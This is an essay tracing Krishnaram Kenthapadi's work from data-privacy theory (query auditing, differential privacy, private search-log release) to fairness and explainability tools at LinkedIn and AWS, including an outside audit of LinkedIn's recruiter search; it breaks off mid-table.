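# Krishnaram Kenthapadi's career, from data privacy theory to responsible AI in industry

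## Privacy research at Stanford and Microsoft, 2001 to 2014

Krishnaram Kenthapadi is a computer scientist who works on responsible AI, the industry's term for the fairness, privacy, explainability, safety and monitoring of AI systems. According to CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, he earned a BTech at the institute in 2001 and a PhD at Stanford in 2006. He then became a researcher at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley. According to The Org, a directory of company staff, he worked at LinkedIn from December 2014 to November 2019 and advised the start-up Fiddler AI from February 2019 until he left LinkedIn. He then became a principal scientist at Amazon Web Services. By 2022 he was chief scientist at Fiddler, according to his Embedded Vision Summit speaker profile. His homepage now lists him as Chief Scientist, Clinical AI, at Oracle Health, but doesn't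 give a start date.

Kenthapadi's early work is mathematical, and most of it concerns how to share data while protecting privacy. A hospital, for example, may want researchers to learn how heart disease varies with age without learning anything about a particular patient. His doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, written under Rajeev Motwani, studied two approaches. The hospital can publish a version of its data altered to protect patients, or it can keep the data and answer questions about it. For the first approach, he gave approximation algorithms for k-anonymity, a rule under which every published record must look the same as at least k − 1 others. He also proposed grouping similar records and publishing only the centre of each group, with a minimum group size. His results on the second approach matter most for what came later.

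### When a refusal gives the answer away

An auditor is a program that stands between a database and the people asking it questions. It compares each new question with the answers it has already given, then either replies truthfully or refuses. Researchers already had methods for an offline version, in which the auditor checks whether a finished list of questions and answers exposed anybody. In 2005, Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim showed that running the same check live, and refusing whenever the true answer would complete a breach, fails to protect privacy because a refusal itself reveals information.

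In *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, Shmatikov gives an example credited to Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers, and a breach occurs if the user learns the exact value of one of them. The user asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the maximum, and the auditor refuses to answer. If the maximum were 9, the auditor would have answered, because the user would learn that one of the numbers is 9 but not which one. Answering would cause a breach only if the maximum were 5, since three numbers that add up to 15 and never exceed 5 must all equal 5. The user can therefore work out all three numbers from the refusal.

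In a second example from the slides, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and a breach means learning one of them to within 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two, and the auditor refuses. From this the user can infer that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. The user next asks for the sum of the second and third. An auditor that ignores its own refusals answers 50, because that answer is harmless on its own. But the user now knows that the second number can't be near 100, so the first two must lie between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50. According to the thesis, an attacker could use some of the auditors in earlier work to compromise a large fraction of the people in a database.

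The remedy is to decide whether to refuse a question without looking at its true answer. A simulatable auditor uses only the past questions, the past answers and the new question, all of which the user already has. It is called simulatable because the user could run the same calculation and predict every refusal, and so learns nothing from one. In the first example, answering the maximum question would expose all the values if they were 5, 5, 5, which is consistent with the sum of 15. The auditor would therefore refuse the question for every database with that sum, including 1, 2, 12.

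The drawback is that the auditor refuses many questions it could have answered safely. The older definition of a breach also counted only exact disclosure, so an attacker could learn a salary to within a dollar without causing a breach. The thesis therefore adds a probabilistic definition of partial disclosure and gives simulatable auditors for both definitions.

### Noise without a trusted administrator

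Instead of refusing some questions, a database can answer all of them with random noise added to each total. With enough noise, nobody can learn much from the result about any one person's record. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith had just defined how much is enough. Their standard, now called differential privacy, guarantees that one person's data barely changes the probability of any published result. *Our Data, Ourselves* (2006), which Kenthapadi wrote with Dwork, McSherry, Ilya Mironov and Moni Naor, loosened that definition and showed how to do without the trusted administrator who holds the data and adds the noise. The paper lists their names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed what.

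Take two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's row, and a mechanism M that answers questions with noise. The guarantee is that, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε limits how much one person's row can multiply the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0.5, the maximum factor is about 1.65. δ is a small allowance for unlikely outcomes where this limit fails. Smaller values of either mean more privacy. The original definition had δ = 0, and the allowance is this paper's main addition to the theory. The paper's term for the property is "δ-approximate ε-indistinguishability"; the usual name today is (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

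For a simple count, where one person can change the total by at most 1, the paper works out how much bell-curve (Gaussian) noise meets the guarantee. If R is the variance of the noise and ε is at most 1, it is enough that

R ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε².

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(2/δ) is about 14.5 and R is about 116, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 11. A reported count would usually be within about 20 of the true one. An error of that size hardly matters to a medical researcher counting 10,000 patients, but it would make a count of 15 useless.

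Moving the true total by 1 has the same effect as shifting the noise by 1, so the bound depends on the ratio of the bell curve's heights at neighbouring points x and x + 1. This ratio is exp(x/R + 1/(2R)), which stays below e^ε until x reaches εR − ½. In this example that is about 57.5, more than five standard deviations out. Noise beyond that point breaks the multiplicative limit, and δ covers the probability that this happens.

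The paper also analyzes exponential noise, whose probability falls off in proportion to exp(−|x|/R), where R is now a scale instead of a variance. This version needs no δ and gives ε = 1/R. Dwork and colleagues say Gaussian noise is somewhat more accurate for a given ε, but for a single count at the settings above, exponential noise with R = 2 is more accurate, with a standard deviation of only about 2.8. With either kind of noise, privacy weakens as more questions are answered. The paper proves that T questions, even when each depends on earlier answers, raise ε and δ to at most T times their values for one question. Ten questions at ε = 0.5 bring the total to 5, which is a weak guarantee because e⁵ is about 148.

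All of this still assumes that somebody honest holds the data. The paper replaces that person with a protocol in five steps, here for a yes-or-no question:

1. Each participant works out her own answer, 0 or 1, and splits it into secret shares for the others. The faulty participants can learn nothing from the shares they hold.
2. The participants jointly check that every hidden value really is 0 or 1, so that no one can count herself a thousand times.
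3. They jointly generate shares of random noise.
4. Each participant adds up the shares she holds, which gives her a share of the noisy total.
5. They pool those shares and reconstruct the noisy total.

The protocol's guarantees hold only when fewer than one third of the participants are faulty, counting any who deliberately cheat.

Step 3, generating the noise, was hard because participants might cheat. If everyone were honest, each person could add a little Gaussian noise to her own value, but a single cheat could add enough to ruin the total. The protocol therefore builds the noise from coin flips. Each participant contributes a hidden bit x, and the group confirms that it is 0 or 1 by checking that x² = x. A cheat could still choose her bit deliberately, so the protocol inverts some of the hidden bits according to a public random sequence, which the participants extract from further bits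 that they contribute and then reveal. When each 0 is counted as −1 and each 1 as +1, the sum of the hidden bits approximately follows a bell curve. With n participants, earlier coin-flipping methods need n times as many secret sharings for large batches of coins.

The proven bound for coin-flip noise is looser than the Gaussian one. It requires at least 64 ln(2/δ)/ε² flips. At the same ε and δ, that is about 3,700 flips, with a standard deviation near 30, almost three times the Gaussian figure. The paper attributes the gap to approximation error and "general slop in the analysis", so removing the administrator may require less noise than the bound implies.

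### Publishing search logs after AOL

Kenthapadi had done part of the 2006 work at Microsoft, and he encountered the same problem in commercial data as a full-time researcher there. The notorious case involved search logs. According to *Publishing Search Logs* (Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues, 2009), AOL released three months of searches by 650,000 users in 2006, having only replaced user IDs with random numbers. Within days, a New York Times reporter traced user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, whose searches included her friends' illnesses. AOL's chief technology officer resigned, and two employees lost their jobs.

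*Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately*, a 2009 paper by Aleksandra Korolova, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Alexandros Ntoulas, proposed publishing a list of queries instead of the search log itself. Each query would have an approximate count and approximate numbers of clicks on its results. Korolova was then a Stanford student interning at Microsoft, and she later audited LinkedIn from outside the company.

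The method caps each user's influence by keeping only their first d queries and first d_c clicks. It then counts how often each query occurs, adds random noise, and publishes the query only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold K. Each published query gets a count with fresh noise. The method also publishes noisy click counts for the ten web addresses that the search engine returns for that query. The addresses themselves need no protection, because anybody can type the query and see them.

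Theorem 1 of the paper turns these settings into a privacy guarantee. The noise follows the Laplace distribution, which is the exponential noise of the 2006 paper, with scale b for choosing queries, b_q for query counts and b_c for click counts. When the threshold is high compared with the noise, the theorem gives

ε = d/b + d/b_q + d_c/b_c and δ = (d/2) · exp((d − K)/b).

If each user contributes one query and one click, and all three noise scales are 10, each stage adds 0.1 to ε, so ε = 0.3. A threshold of 132 gives δ = ½ · exp(−13.1), or about one in a million. If only one person has typed her credit card number into the search box, the method publishes it only if the noise exceeds 131, which has probability δ.

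The allowance δ from the 2006 paper makes a useful release possible. The method could not work with δ = 0 because it publishes only queries that somebody typed. A query unique to one person therefore has some chance of appearing if she is in the log and none if she is not. With δ = 0, the first probability could be at most a fixed multiple of the second, which is impossible when the second is zero. Götz and colleagues prove more generally that, when the range of possible queries is large enough, any method with δ = 0 that reliably keeps even a small fraction of the frequent queries will publish so many rare ones that an empty list would be more accurate.

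Korolova and colleagues tested the method on a week of logs from a major search engine, from October 2007, with e^ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They could publish at most about 0.75% of the distinct queries. Because those were the popular ones, they accounted for between 10% and 35% of all searches, with the peak at about 20 queries per user. Stricter privacy reduced this share surprisingly little. At 21 queries per user, cutting e^ε from 10 to 2 lowered it from 33.4% to 27.6%.

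They also tested the published data on two practical tasks, using a year of logs. When they ranked human fears by counting searches that contain "fear of", the published data gave the same top nine as the original log, in a slightly different order. The published data was less useful for suggesting advertising keywords from a set of starting websites. It yielded 14% to 25% as many suggestions as the original log for a shoe shop's site, and only 4% to 7% as many for sites about depression and suicide.

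These experiments provide weaker privacy than their headline settings suggest. "Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately" advises keeping δ below one divided by the number of users. The δ of 10⁻⁵ used in the experiments meets that only for a log of fewer than 100,000 people, and a major search engine's log surely covers more. The quoted ε covers only the choice of queries, and publishing the counts adds to the privacy loss. The keyword test did not cap clicks, so Theorem 1 does not strictly apply to its click counts. Kenthapadi and his coauthors also acknowledged an attack they could not prevent, in which someone who opens K + 5b accounts (182 in the example above) and types the same stolen card number into each will get the search engine to publish it.

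Götz and colleagues, who had found the same basic algorithm independently, objected to the guarantee because the δ of the 2006 definition limits the risk to each person separately. They preferred probabilistic differential privacy, which requires that with probability at least 1 − δ the published list stays within the ε limit for everyone in the log at once. For the example above, with its threshold of 132 and a log of 500,000 users, their formula gives a bound of about 0.51 in place of the one-in-a-million δ. Raising the threshold to about 194 lowers the bound to 0.001, the level they use in their own experiments, so their objection can be met without changing the algorithm.

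To prove that the two guarantees differ, they construct an algorithm that satisfies the weaker one even though every one of its outputs counts as a breach. The algorithm publishes a random search history drawn from all conceivable histories except the first user's. The breach is less alarming than it sounds, because an output reveals only that the first user did not have that particular history, out of an astronomical number.

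Götz and colleagues could publish 3,334 of about three million distinct queries from a month of data on 500,000 users, taking one query from each user. They also published counts of single keywords, taking up to six from each user, and used them to decide which parts of a search engine's index to keep in memory. For this task, their output did better than a k-anonymous log over a range of settings. The published data covered too few cases to be much use for suggesting alternative queries, which depends on pairs of successive searches. *Differentially Private Search Log Sanitization with Optimal Output Utility* (2011) credits Korolova's group with the first use of differential privacy on search logs. It also repeats the objection about δ and adds that the method produces totals in which a researcher can no longer follow any individual user.

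### Textbooks and awards

In work unrelated to privacy, Kenthapadi and Rakesh Agrawal's group at Microsoft looked for ways to improve school textbooks in developing countries automatically. One model flagged badly written sections by combining the complexity of the sentences with a measure of how unrelated each section's key concepts were to one another. The group had no large set of textbook sections rated by experts, so they tuned the model on earlier and later versions of web encyclopedia articles, assuming that articles improve with editing. They then applied it to Indian textbooks. A companion method searched the web for suitable pictures and assigned them to sections so that no picture appeared twice in a chapter. Paid online judges mostly found the pictures helpful, but their ratings do not show whether pupils learned more.

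According to his QCon speaker profile, Kenthapadi won a best student paper award from SODA, a conference on algorithms. His homepage also lists Gold Star and technology transfer awards for his work at Microsoft Research. In 2014, the year he left for LinkedIn, he co-chaired the ACM Symposium on Computing for Development.

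## Fairness and privacy in LinkedIn's products, 2014 to 2019

At LinkedIn, Kenthapadi led the AI team's work on fairness, explainability and privacy, according to the conference profile *Krishnaram Kenthapadi*. He also represented the company on the AETHER (AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research) advisory board at Microsoft, which bought LinkedIn in 2016. His best-documented projects from these years are a privacy system for advertising reports and a fairness system for recruiters' searches.

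### Repeatable noise in advertising reports

LinkedIn tells advertisers how many members saw or clicked an advertisement, with breakdowns by job title, company and other traits. Kenthapadi and Tran (2018), in *PriPeARL*, showed how an advertiser could use these counts to find out what one person clicked. For example, a campaign might target senior directors in the United States who studied at Cornell. Thousands of members match, but a given company may employ only one, and anyone can find her name by searching LinkedIn. The company's line in the report then shows whether she clicked. Hiding small counts doesn't prevent this. If LinkedIn hides counts below ten, the advertiser can create nine fake accounts with the same traits and click with each of them, so that a count appears only if she clicked too.

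An attacker can also compare reports from successive days. If an advertisement gets a single new click, and the counts for "CEO" and for "LinkedIn" as an employer both rise by one, LinkedIn's chief executive clicked it.

PriPeARL adds Laplace noise to the breakdowns, as Kenthapadi's 2009 method did for search logs. But LinkedIn published no one-off list here, and an advertiser can load the same report a thousand times. If each load brought fresh noise, the average would settle on the true count. Honest customers would also see their figures change for no reason. The system therefore gives each question permanent noise. It combines the details of the question (the advertisement, the statistic, the trait and the period) with a secret key, and converts them into a number p between 0 and 1 that looks random but is the same every time. It then computes

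noise = −(1/ε) · sgn(p − ½) · ln(1 − 2|p − ½|),

where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and rounds the result. At ε = 1, p = 0.9 gives 1.61, so the advertiser always sees the true count plus 2. The key has to stay secret because anyone who had it could calculate the noise and subtract it.

An advertiser might instead ask different questions that have the same answer. For example, she could find January's clicks by adding those for 1–10 January to those for 11–31 January, or those for 1–11 to those for 12–31. If each split had new noise, she could average it out. PriPeARL prevents this with a fixed hierarchy of three-hour blocks, days, months and quarters. It divides any period into as few of these blocks as possible, and the noise for each block never changes. Both ways of splitting January therefore add up the same 31 noisy daily figures.

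The hierarchy also made long reports more accurate. LinkedIn's first version stored a noisy count for each day and added the counts up. At ε = 1, ignoring rounding, the noise in a 30-day total has a standard deviation of about 7.7 with daily counts, compared with 1.4 for a single monthly count. But with the hierarchy, a running total can occasionally fall when a period ends and one noisy count replaces several.

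In tests on advertising data from December 2017, the average error at ε = 1 was below 1, and about 95% of the counts were within 2 of the true value. The median true count was only 1 or 2, so many small counts were badly distorted in relative terms. LinkedIn shows advertisers only the ten largest values for each trait, where an error of 2 matters less.

The formal guarantee is weak. It covers a single click or view, so a member who clicks many times gets less protection. One click can also affect 36 counts, because the system counts clicks by six traits and three lengths of time block, separately for campaigns and accounts. This brings the total ε to 36. Since e³⁶ is more than four quadrillion, the bound provides almost no protection, and Kenthapadi and Tran acknowledge that it "may not be meaningful in practice". The system is useful in practice because it blocks the attacks they describe.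 It had run in LinkedIn's advertising reports for more than a year when they published.

### Re-ranking recruiters' searches

LinkedIn Recruiter is a search tool for people who are hiring. It retrieves the members who match a recruiter's criteria, and machine learning models rank them by the likelihood of a successful hire. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) added fairness-aware re-ranking, which reorders these results so that groups appear in chosen proportions.

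LinkedIn bases its target gender proportions on the candidates who match a search. If 48,000 women and 32,000 men match, the target is 60% women and 40% men. If women make up 10% of the matches, the target is 10%, regardless of their share of the population. Geyik and colleagues assume that everyone who matches is qualified. Under that assumption, the target meets a standard called equal opportunity, under which a qualified person's chance of appearing near the top doesn't depend on gender. The system relies on inferred gender, so its results depend on how accurate the inference is.

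For a group with desired share p, the algorithms try to satisfy

⌊p · k⌋ ≤ number of the group's members in the top k ≤ ⌈p · k⌉

at every rank k. The brackets round down on the left and up on the right. The rule applies at every rank because a recruiter is more likely to respond to candidates who appear early.

DetGreedy, the algorithm that LinkedIn deployed, fills the list from the top. If any group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm picks the best-scoring remaining candidate from the groups in that position. Otherwise it picks the best-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum. In one of the paper's examples, the algorithm has filled nine places and must now choose the tenth candidate:

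| Group | Desired share | Members in the top 9 | Minimum at rank 10 | Maximum at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 0.30 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every group already has its minimum, and B has reached its maximum, so DetGreedy takes the higher-scoring of the next candidates from A and C. DetCons, a more cautious algorithm, takes the next candidate from the group that will need another member soonest. It estimates this by dividing each group's maximum by its desired share, which gives 6/0.55 ≈ 10.9 for A and 2/0.15 ≈ 13.3 for C. It therefore takes A's candidate, even if C's has a higher score.

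This caution matters when there are four or more groups. Suppose the desired shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the two small groups have the strongest candidates. DetGreedy gives them the first two places. At rank 3 both large groups are due a member, but only one place is available. Geyik and colleagues prove that this can't happen with three groups or fewer. DetCons never had this problem in their simulations of up to ten groups, but the researchers could not prove that it never would. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy because it was simple and, in the simulations, kept the most high-scoring candidates near the top. The proof applies to gender because LinkedIn's data has no more than three values for it.

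Geyik and colleagues measure the results by skew, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top results to its desired share. A skew of zero means the shares match, and a negative skew means the group is under-represented. If men should make up 40% of the results but only 20 of the top 100 are men, their skew is ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ −0.69. The paper gives −0.3 for this example, which is the base-10 logarithm, not the natural logarithm in its definition. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group.

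In 2018, LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw re-ranked results, and the rest saw the models' original order. Re-ranking raised the share of searches with representative results, in which no gender fell below its minimum at any rank, from 33% to 95%. Average MinSkew in the top 100 improved from −0.259 to −0.011, so the worse-represented gender rose from about 77% to about 99% of its target share. Re-ranking made no statistically significant difference to the number of messages recruiters sent or candidates accepted. LinkedIn then released it to all Recruiter users worldwide.

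The fairness results mostly confirm that the software worked, because the algorithm enforces the same minimums that define a representative search. The message counts were more informative for LinkedIn because they suggested it could make the change without putting off its customers. Geyik and colleagues don't give the message counts by gender, so the trial can't show whether recruiters contacted or hired more women.

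### An outside audit

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) believe their paper, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, is the first outside study of the search tool. Korolova, Kenthapadi's coauthor on the 2009 search-log paper, was one of the auditors. The team began collecting data in December 2024, five years after Kenthapadi left LinkedIn, and the company may have changed the system by then.

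The auditors worked without LinkedIn's permission, using Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product, at $170 a month. By May 2025 they had run 78 different searches and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches used job titles such as "civil engineer" in the New York area, and the auditors recorded the top 200 results. They based the other 38 on real job advertisements and kept these searches narrow enough to retrieve every matching candidate, which let them estimate each gender's target share. They repeated most of the searches on five consecutive days.

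The auditors inferred gender from first names, mainly using US government records of baby names. When two of them checked 5,700 profiles by hand, they agreed with 95% of the labels. Race was much harder to infer. Software that guesses race from names did so poorly that the auditors reduced its categories to "non-Hispanic White" and "other", and even then it matched their judgements only 72% of the time.

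In nearly every search based on a job advertisement, women were under-represented in the top 25 results. The gap narrowed lower in the ranking and had almost disappeared by about rank 75. Across 72 searches, average MinSkew was −0.360 at rank 25 and −0.213 at rank 100, so the worse-represented gender had roughly 70% of its target share at rank 25 and 81% at rank 100, compared with the 99% that LinkedIn had reported.

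Some of this gap is due to chance, because even a randomly ordered list will often miss its target in a small sample. Behzad and colleagues estimated the effect by shuffling the candidates:

| Women's average skew | Rank 25 | Rank 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Job-title searches | −0.253 | −0.104 |
| Searches based on job advertisements | −0.144 | −0.090 |
| Random order | −0.105 | −0.072 |

The real rankings were worse for women than a random order, but the difference was large only near the top of the job-title searches. The auditors never saw the full candidate list for those searches, so their targets were less reliable there.

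It is unclear whether LinkedIn was still using the 2019 re-ranking. Behzad and colleagues conclude that the company "likely" makes some adjustment based on demographics, because the disparities fade further down the list. This is weak evidence, since the top of any list comes to resemble the whole as more of it is counted, and six of the eight lists with the most complete data had fewer than 170 candidates. The auditors also saw larger gaps than DetGreedy would have allowed, as it would have kept each gender within one candidate of its target at every rank. LinkedIn may have replaced the algorithm, or may still run it on gender labels and candidate lists that differ from the auditors'.

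When the auditors repeated the searches on later days, women who had been in the top 25 on the first day were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out. The difference was about 4 points in the top 50 and was no longer significant by rank 75. Turnover was high for both groups. In the job-title searches, 81% of the women and 73% of the men in a top 25 had left it four days later. The auditors could not tell whether people dropped out because they had been hired or because the algorithm had reordered the list. The 2019 system treats each ranking separately, so it was not designed to even out turnover.

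The auditors found racial disparities in individual searches but no consistent pattern. Their race labels were too unreliable to support much of a conclusion.

Behzad and colleagues list several other limits. Recruiter Lite hides the details of members who are more than three connections away from the account holder, so some candidates were missing from the data. Real recruiters may search for different things, and they often refine a search after seeing the first results. The auditors also wanted to test the system with invented profiles, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered this. They warn that their sample is a small part of the network and may not represent the rest.

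### Biographies and the candidate pool

Re-ranking takes the retrieved candidates as given. If the retrieval software returns too few women, the target for women will be too low, and the final list will reproduce the error. Kenthapadi and Geyik worked with researchers from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Massachusetts Lowell on two studies of how such errors arise. Neither study tested LinkedIn's systems.

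For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which states the person's job, and trained three kinds of classifier to predict the occupation from the rest. One classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. As a result, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would therefore see an even smaller share of women than there is in the profession.

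Across occupations, classifiers tended to do worse on whichever gender was in the minority. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and their advantage in being correctly classified was between 0.82 and 0.86. Deleting first names and gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.71 and 0.74. Other words, such as "husband" and "women", still indicated gender. A program could correctly guess a person's gender from the remaining text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, on data where random guessing would score 50%.

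In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce these gaps without using protected attributes, traits such as gender and race that should not put people at a disadvantage. Employers often lack such data, and the law may forbid them to use it. The method instead represents each person's name as a word embedding, a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which a word appears. These numbers reflect associations with gender, race and age. The method needs names only during training, when it penalises the classifier if its confidence in the right answer varies with the embedding of a person's name.

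On a standard income dataset, the method reduced the typical difference between men and women in the rate of correct recognition from 0.299 to 0.163, and the difference by race from 0.120 to 0.080, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the dataset contains no names, so Romanov and colleagues invented them from each person's recorded race and gender. The names therefore matched those traits closely, which made the test unusually easy.

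On the real biographies, the gender difference fell only from 0.173 to 0.165. Deleting names and pronouns, without any penalty, lowered it to 0.111. The penalty had little effect partly because the classifier, which had a vocabulary of more than 11,000 words, fitted its training data too closely. In one experiment, the difference was 0.05 on the biographies it had trained on and 0.112 on new ones. According to NAACL's *Best Paper Awards*, the paper won the prize for best thematic paper at NAACL, a leading conference on language processing.

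Kenthapadi's last LinkedIn project to appear was the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit. *LiFT* (Vasudevan and Kenthapadi, 2020) presents it as a software library for measuring bias in datasets too large for one computer. According to Explore AI Ethics' *Addressing bias in large-scale AI applications* (2020), the toolkit checks both training data and finished models, and tests whether differences in performance between groups are statistically significant. By the time it was released, Kenthapadi was building similar measures at Amazon.

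## Tools for bias, explanation and monitoring at Amazon Web Services

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, Kenthapadi led work on fairness, explainability and privacy. His profiles don't give exact dates for the post, but a paper from August 2021 still lists him there. He says on his homepage that he shaped the tool SageMaker Clarify "from inception to launch". Many other people also worked on it. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has 21 authors, with Kenthapadi listed last.

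SageMaker is the AWS service on which customers build, train and run machine learning models. Clarify, launched in December 2020, added bias measurements and explanations to it. Customers had told AWS that they were doing this work by hand, writing their own code to connect open-source packages, collecting screenshots for risk teams and regulators, and repeating the tests after a model went into use.

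### Bias before and after training

Clarify first measures bias in the training data, before there is a model. Suppose a lender's records cover 200 men and 100 women, and it approved 120 of the men and 45 of the women. If q_a is the approval rate of the group that may be at an advantage and q_d is the rate of the group that may be at a disadvantage, the difference in positive proportions in labels is

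DPL = q_a − q_d = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15.

After training, Clarify compares the model's predictions in the same way. If the model approves 130 of the men and 39 of the women, the gap has grown from 15 percentage points to 26. Clarify also reports the ratio of the two rates, called disparate impact:

DI = 0.39 / 0.65 = 0.6.

A gap in overall rates can be misleading. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted men at a higher rate than women, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Clarify can therefore calculate the disparity within each category of an attribute the customer picks, such as department, and average the results weighted by category size, though a badly chosen attribute could hide real discrimination.

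Hardt and colleagues demonstrate the metrics on 1,000 German credit applications, comparing foreign workers with everyone else. Past outcomes differed little between the groups, but the trained model had a disparate impact of 0.73. It rejected a larger share of creditworthy applicants among foreign workers than in the comparison group, though its approvals of foreign workers were more often correct. The comparison group had only about 30 of the 1,000 applicants, and the published figures imply that the model approved nearly all of them. With so few people, chance could account for much of the gap.

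### Dividing the credit for a prediction

Clarify explains predictions with feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the credit for a model's output. It calculates these shares using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who cooperated to earn it. Clarify treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payout.

Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 30% chance of repaying a loan. With another applicant Ana's income but typical savings, the figure is 50%. With her savings but a typical income, it is 40%, and with both her income and her savings, it is 80%. Her income adds 20 points if it is included first and 40 if it is included after her savings, so its Shapley value is the average, 30 points. Her savings add 10 points if included first and 30 if included after her income, for an average of 20. The two Shapley values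 add up to the full 50-point increase.

With M inputs, the value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every combination of the other inputs and f is the model's output for a combination. With 50 inputs there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion, so exact calculation is impractical. Clarify uses an approximation called KernelSHAP. It tries a sample of the combinations, fills in the missing inputs with baseline values, and fits a weighted linear formula whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. To rank the inputs for a model as a whole, Clarify averages the sizes of their values over many predictions.

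KernelSHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on almost any model that produces a score. Faster versions exist for particular types of model, but Hardt and colleagues chose the slower KernelSHAP so that all of SageMaker's customers could use the same method.

### Alerts for models in use

A model can become biased or inaccurate when the people using it change. Clarify therefore repeats its measurements on live data, for example every hour, and raises an alert if they drift too far from their original values. For bias, the customer sets an acceptable range. Because an hour's data may be sparse, Clarify uses many random resamples of the data to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the bias metric, and raises an alert only if the whole interval falls outside the range.

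To monitor explanations, Clarify compares the inputs' original importance ranking with the new one. It divides each input's original importance score by log₂(rank + 1), using the input's new rank, and adds up the results. It then divides this sum by the same sum calculated with the original ranks, so an unchanged ranking scores 1. A score below 0.9 triggers an alert.

This threshold is fairly lenient. If three inputs had importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the top two swapped places, the score would be about 0.906 and there would be no alert. Reversing the whole order would give 0.81. The score also stays at 1 if one input becomes far more important but the order stays the same.

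These alerts run through a companion service, SageMaker Model Monitor. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the service records a model's inputs and outputs and checks them in hourly batches. In one case, a lender made applicants' age optional after training a model that relied on it, and the service flagged the missing values. Kenthapadi is one of the paper's seven authors, but the service launched in December 2019, a month after he left LinkedIn, so others probably built most of the original version before he arrived. AWS added the bias and explanation alerts a year after the launch.

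Nigenda and colleagues tested the bias alerts on census data. With about 2,000 records, the service almost always decided correctly whether to raise an alert. With 200, it was right more than 80% of the time when the bias was large or within the acceptable range, and slightly less often when it was moderate. They chose samples of 200, accepting a fair number of false or missed alerts. They also chose five resamples, the only setting where more data did not bring the usual accuracy when there was no bias to report.

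### Speed and customers

Measuring bias is cheap because it mostly involves counting. Explanations take much longer, since the model has to make a new prediction for every combination of inputs that KernelSHAP tries. Hardt and colleagues timed both on enlarged copies of the German credit data:

| Analysis | Records | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the data | 1,000,000 | 1 | $0.03 |
| Bias in predictions | 1,000,000 | 14 | $0.13 |
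| Feature attributions | 1,000 | 16 | $0.13 |
| Feature attributions | 10,000 | 90 | $0.71 |
| Feature attributions | 100,000 | 811 | $6.43 |

The attribution runs used one machine for the analysis and one for the model. Using two of each cut the largest job from more than 13 hours to 3 hours 17 minutes. The gain was bigger than expected because the single-machine version had left some processor cores idle. Most customers ran much smaller jobs. Half finished within four minutes and 99% within two hours.

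In the first few months, 64% of jobs computed explanations and 36% measured bias. AutoPilot, a SageMaker feature that builds models with little human input, began running Clarify automatically in March 2021 and accounted for 54% of the explanation jobs.

The lender Zopa used Clarify with a fraud detection model. Whenever the model flagged an application, Zopa's data scientists gave the underwriter the inputs that had contributed most to the score. The German football league used Clarify with a model that estimates the chance of a shot going in. Angle and distance to the goal mattered most overall, but when Jadon Sancho scored for Borussia Dortmund against Augsburg in January 2020, the lack of pressure from defenders was among the main reasons for the model's high estimate. Both customers used Clarify to explain their models, and the paper has no example of a customer who found a bias with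 it and corrected it.

AWS's biggest usability lesson was that it could not rely on people reading the documentation. Early users had to write a configuration file by hand, and they often made mistakes or measured the wrong column. AWS added menus and tools that write the file for them. Together with AutoPilot's automatic set-up, these changes helped cut failed jobs by 75%.

### Explanations from near-identical models

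Kenthapadi also worked on a study of how far people can trust explanations like these. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) tested KernelSHAP and three methods that use a model's gradients, across four language models from the BERT family and four tasks, including the occupation biographies from *Bias in Bios*.

For each of the 16 combinations, the researchers trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. The two gave the same answer on the vast majority of texts. For those texts, they took the quarter of the words that each explanation ranked highest and divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. They then compared a trained classifier with one whose final layers were still random, so it had learned nothing about the task.

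| Method | Overlap between two trained classifiers | Overlap between trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Saliency | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

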